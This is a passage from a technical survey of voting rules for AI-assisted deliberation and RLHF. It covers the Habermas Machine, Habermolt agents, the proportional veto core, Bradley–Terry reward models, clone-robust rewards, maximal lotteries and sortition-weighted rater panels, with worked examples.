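In an experiment described in the appendix to the 2022 paper, the system selected statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted scores. Each formula should have produced the statements that did best by its own standard when participants rated them, but none did. In the only comparison with a clear difference, statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than statements selected by the minimum. The researchers suggest that selecting by the average already raised the lowest scores, which left little for the other formulas to improve. Errors in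 the predictions could also have hidden a real difference.

### Habermolt

In the Habermas Machine, people write the opinions and cast the final votes. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do both for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It checks the open deliberations on a schedule and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It then writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the statements. The Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings. At the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

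Deliberations have no fixed rounds, so a new statement can arrive after other agents have submitted their rankings. The site then inserts it at the median rank of each existing ranking. This can favor the new statement, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. Suppose a new option D enters the 21-voter example, where 10 voters rank A, B, C; 8 rank B, C, A; and 3 rank C, A, B. If D is inserted second on every ballot, it beats A by 11 to 10, B by 13 to 8 and C by 18 to 3. D becomes the Condorcet winner before any voter has considered it, because no other option was the first choice of a majority.

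Agents can later change where they rank the statement. But Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they cite as a sign that agents rarely revise their rankings.

The agents' opinions also resemble one another. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 within a deliberation, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average fell to 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the similarity reflects the language model's own leanings.

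If many agents rank statements alike because they run on similar models, the Schulze method will treat the models' shared leaning as a majority. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because it concerns copies of an option, not copies of a voter. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system had ever revised an opinion.

Unlike the Habermas Machine studies, the Habermolt study compares Schulze with another way of counting the same rankings. Low and colleagues tried ten methods of producing a group statement on ten deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the results. For representativeness, each judge used an agent's profile and opinion to decide whether the agent would prefer the method's statement to one written in a single basic model call. For actionability, it rated from 1 to 5 how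 close the statement came to a usable policy. Five of the methods scored as follows, with the OpenAI judge's score first:

| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze on the agents' rankings | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Bradley–Terry on the same rankings | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single basic model call | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single model call with a request to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
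| Bradley–Terry on agents' rankings of 15 drafts by one model | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Schulze was the most representative of the ten methods according to both judges. Its lead over Bradley–Terry on the same rankings was only 0.05 with each judge. This is weak evidence that Schulze is better, because there were only ten deliberations and no users rated the statements. The larger gap between Schulze and the method in the last row is also weak evidence about the voting rule, because the two methods chose from different sets of statements.

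Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and actionability, and that agents do not recognize the more specific statement as their own. Only the OpenAI judge's scores clearly support the second conclusion. The Anthropic judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the Schulze winner (0.87 against 0.93) and nearly twice as actionable.

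## Other rules for common ground and for human feedback

The Schulze method elects any option that beats every other by a majority, even if the majority is narrow and the other voters object strongly. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this makes it a poor rule for finding common ground. They imagine a language model that nearly always writes a neutral summary but occasionally insults a minority. Suppose it produces 99 neutral statements, which the voters consider interchangeable, and one insulting statement, which 51 of 100 voters prefer to the neutral ones. The insulting statement beats each neutral one by 51 to 49, so the Schulze method elects it.

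Chooi and colleagues present this as a drawback of independence of clones, which keeps the 99 neutral statements from counting for more than one statement would. The Borda count lacks that property but also elects the insult. If a tie is worth half a point, the insult gets 51 × 99 = 5,049 points and each neutral statement gets 4,949. The problem comes from majority rule, so protecting the minority requires a rule that also counts what people reject.

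### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The larger a coalition of voters is, the more statements it can block. A coalition with a share t of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up a share of more than 1 − t of all statements. The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block.

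To block the insult, the 49% minority needs a set of statements it prefers that is larger than 51%. The neutral statements make up 99%, so the minority blocks it. The majority would need a set larger than 49% to block the neutral statements, but it prefers only the insult to them, which makes up 1%.

In the 21-voter example, Schulze elects A, but the core contains only B. Any 8 voters can block an option they all rank last, because they are more than a third of the voters and prefer two thirds of the options to it. A and C are therefore blocked, since 8 voters rank A last and 10 rank C last, but only 3 rank B last. The 13 voters who prefer A to B cannot block B either, because a group that agrees on only one better option needs at least 15 voters.

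The rule would also matter in the Habermas Machine's groups of five. With 16 drafts, one member could block any of the three they ranked lowest. In the final vote on four statements, one member alone could not block any, but two members who ranked the same statement last could block it. If three members rank a statement first and the other two rank it last, Schulze elects it but the core excludes it.

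With m statements and m − 1 voters, a statement in the core can be found by having each voter in turn strike out their least favorite remaining statement. The one that survives is in the core for the following reason. If k voters all prefer every statement in some set to the survivor, each of them struck out something they liked less than the survivor, so the other m − k − 1 voters must have struck out the whole set. The set therefore has at most m − k − 1 statements, which is too few to block the survivor.

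Chooi and colleagues extend the guarantee to populations and collections of statements too large to examine in full. Their procedure draws statements and voters at random, and the number of draws it needs depends on the precision required, not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of draws, and they prove that no procedure can do much better.

The strength of the veto depends on how often the model writes each kind of statement. If half of its statements were insults, the 49% could no longer block them, and the 51% could block the neutral ones. Whoever chooses the model therefore influences how much protection a minority gets. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, generating each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter.

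### A test with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compare voting rules by measuring how far each rule's winner is from the core. They raise the blocking threshold from 1 − t to 1 − t + ε and find the smallest ε at which no coalition can block the winner. This critical epsilon is 0 for a statement in the core and 0.99 − 0.51 = 0.48 for the insult.

They tested six political topics, with ten sets of 100 simulated voters for each. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote one statement from the viewpoint of each voter and then ranked all 100 statements as each voter would. The voting rules saw only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, but the researchers calculated the critical epsilon of each winner from all 100 of both. The averages were:

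| Rule | Abortion | Range across the other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 |

The veto rule's lead is no surprise, since it is designed to find statements in the core. Schulze's average on abortion is more than ten times the veto rule's, but it is only about one percentage point, far below the 0.48 for the insult. An average this low suggests that cases like the insult were rare, though it doesn't rule out an occasional bad result. The voters were synthetic, and the same model wrote and ranked the statements. The order of the voting rules may still hold more widely, because Chooi and colleagues found it again in real elections from the PrefLib collection.

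Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the Habermas Machine's statements at least in proportion to the minority's size. Chooi and colleagues reply that this holds only on average, and that a minority in a particular group needs a guarantee. One way to provide it while keeping Schulze would be to remove the statements outside the core and then hold the Schulze vote on the rest.

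The researchers also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement. With the 20 statements and their rankings in its prompt, it scored 0.0030 on abortion, better than Schulze. When all the voters were conservatives, its score rose to 0.1980, worse than a random statement's 0.1751, while the veto rule scored 0.0013. A model can evidently fail to find common ground when a group's views are unusual, which is a reason to keep some form of vote.

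### Writing for the least satisfied member

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) builds fairness into the writing of a statement, whereas a vote can only choose among existing drafts. It represents each member by a language model prompted with that member's opinion. As the statement grows, each model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A statement's score for a member is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the member's model gave to the statement's tokens. The search looks for the statement whose lowest score across members is highest. The paper's best method, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step.

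They tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. For each statement, they recorded the highest perplexity across the members' models, where lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine that uses prompts instead of fine-tuning, and 15.69 for the original.

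These figures are weak evidence about whether people would prefer the statements. Beam search optimizes the same kind of score that the test measures, and Llama 3.1 8B both generated its statements and scored them. A different model generated the original Habermas Machine's statements, which could explain some of the gap. Blair and Larson found a fairly low correlation between Llama's probabilities and ratings from 42 people. The method also has to compare one member's scores with another's, as the Habermas Machine's 2022 predecessor did.

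Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee for a related method that draws a statement at random. Under that method, no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. They prove no fairness guarantee for a single statement.

### How RLHF combines preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also must combine the judgments of people who disagree. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behavior.

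The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model like the Habermas Machine's, except that each answer has one score r for all raters. Fitting it means finding the scores that minimize this sum over all the comparisons:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why the result ranks answers as Borda does in an ideal case. In that case the data cover every pair equally often, they match the raters' true preferences, and the model can give each answer any score. At the minimum, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. This happens when, for every answer y:

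sum over rivals z of the predicted probability that y beats z = sum over rivals z of the share of raters who prefer y to z.

The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of raters. The left side rises with y's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

In the 21-voter example, the right side is 23/21 for A, 26/21 for B and 14/21 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0.60 for A, 0.79 for B and 0 for C, so RLHF favors B, whereas Schulze elects A. The model predicts that 55% of voters prefer B to A, although 62% prefer A. It cannot reproduce the majority cycle, because no three rewards can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

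The language model's training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β controls how far the model may move from its original behavior. If A, B and C start out equally likely, β = 1 gives B a 44% chance and A 36%. With β = 10, the same small difference in reward gives B 88% and A 12%.

Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) write in *Computational Social Choice* that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count and can therefore be manipulated by cloning. The equivalence is exact only in the ideal case. If some answers appear in the data more often than others, the reward model scores each answer against a typical answer in the data. In the 21-voter example, if A and B are equally common and C makes up less than 5/21 of the sampled answers, the reward model ranks A above B, although no voter's preferences have changed.

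Developers sometimes reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

### Why Schulze does not transfer directly

The Schulze method needs a table of pairwise results for a fixed list of options. RLHF data often consist of single comparisons, in each of which one rater chooses between two newly generated answers. If every answer appears in only one comparison, no path connects one pair to another, and every answer that won its comparison ties for first.

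Developers also need a reward for answers that nobody has compared. A reward model can score any text, but a Schulze ranking covers only the options on the list. The Habermas Machine doesn't have this problem because it only has to choose among a fixed set of drafts.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies what can go wrong when a reward has to generalize. In its model, a list of numbers describes each answer's features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The paper considers two requirements for the rule that ranks the answers. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences contain no cycles, and some set of weights can produce the ranking they form, the rule chooses that ranking.

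Bradley–Terry fitting fails both requirements, even when every rater ranks every answer. In the counterexample, a majority ranks six answers a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the other raters rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But the two answers in each pair (a and a′, b and b′, c and c′) have nearly identical features, so their order hardly affects the loss. The fitted weights depend mainly on comparisons between answers from different pairs, and those weights put c above c′. If each answer's score could be set independently of its features, Bradley–Terry would respect the unanimous preference, as Borda does.

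Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top and never reverses a unanimous preference. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there. They prove that the rule meets both requirements, always puts a majority's first choice first, and never demotes the winner because a rater moved it up. It ignores the size of each victory, so unlike Schulze, it still needs a tie-break in the 21-voter example.

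These results are theoretical. Real reward models learn their features as well as the weights, so they are more flexible than the model in the proofs. Ge and colleagues also point to earlier projects that inferred each person's full ranking from a few comparisons and then applied a voting rule. Developers could use Schulze the same way to choose among a fixed set of answers, but they would still have to turn its choices into a training signal for new answers.

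### Making rewards robust to clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, address the sensitivity to copies. They require that adding an answer very similar to an existing one should hardly change any reward, and they prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this requirement. They instead weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then share weight instead of each counting in full.

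Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method meets the requirement if raters' preferences change only gradually between similar answers. The proof assumes that the data reflect raters' true preferences on every pair of answers, which is rarely the case in RLHF. In a small test, gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art under the standard method, while the rewards from the weighted method stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed the test to show the problem, so it does not indicate how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

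Unlike Schulze's guarantee, this one covers near-clones, but someone has to choose a measure of similarity between texts. Schulze needs only the ballots. The remedy otherwise behaves like Borda, so B still gets the highest reward if A, B and C have equal weights.

### Maximal lotteries

A language model does not have to give the same answer every time, so an aggregation rule for RLHF can assign probabilities to the options instead of choosing one winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that the expected margin against any rival option or lottery is never negative.

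In the 21-voter example, A beats B by a margin of 5, B beats C by 15 and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 15/21, B with 1/21 and C with 5/21. Its expected margins against the three options are:

- against A: (1/21) × (−5) + (5/21) × 1 = 0
- against B: (15/21) × 5 + (5/21) × (−15) = 0
- against C: (15/21) × (−1) + (1/21) × 15 = 0

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B, the Borda winner, rarely comes up, because its probability depends on C's one-vote margin over A. C comes up almost a quarter of the time, although 18 of the 21 voters prefer B. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but it is harder to defend for a group that needs a single statement.

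If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Adding clones does not change their group's total probability of being chosen. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery. The method trains a language model to write answers that people would, on average, prefer to those of any rival model. It uses predictions of which of two answers people prefer instead of a single score for each answer, so it can represent cycles and still handle new text. In controlled experiments, the researchers found that the method followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

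Maximal lotteries do not protect minorities any better than Schulze does. The rules give these results in the two main examples:

| Rule | 21 voters | 99 neutral statements and one insult |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | A | The insult |
| Borda, or Bradley–Terry with equal comparisons | B | The insult |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | Three-way tie | The insult |
| Maximal lottery | A 71%, C 24%, B 5% | The insult, every time |
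| Proportional veto core | B | Any neutral statement |

### Choosing a rule and choosing the raters

Since every voting rule gives up some desirable property, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose using the voting data to help choose a rule. Their method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule under consideration to both, and measures how much the two rankings differ. It selects the rule with the smallest expected difference. They suggest that this could make RLHF depend less on which raters take part.

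Someone still has to draw up the list of acceptable rules, because a rule that ignores the voters and always returns the same ranking would be perfectly consistent. Consistency also doesn't ensure fairness. If voters split 51–49 over the insult, random halves of them would often disagree about it, which would count against majority rule. If they split 80–20, the halves would nearly always agree, and the method would not penalize majority rule for overriding the 20%.

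The choice of raters can matter as well as the rule. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM data set. They used a lottery of the kind that selects citizens' assemblies, and matched the panel to the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's choices and another on the choices of all 1,394 people. An AI judge compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write, and preferred the model trained on the panel's choices 61.8% of the time.

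Representativeness may not explain all of that gain. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's choices, weighting each rater by their chance of being selected for the panel. They prove that this weighting gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. But the judge preferred the weighted model to the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The larger gain could therefore come partly from the particular panel drawn, or from repeated training on a much smaller set of choices. The panel also matched US demographics better than it represented US residents, because only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.
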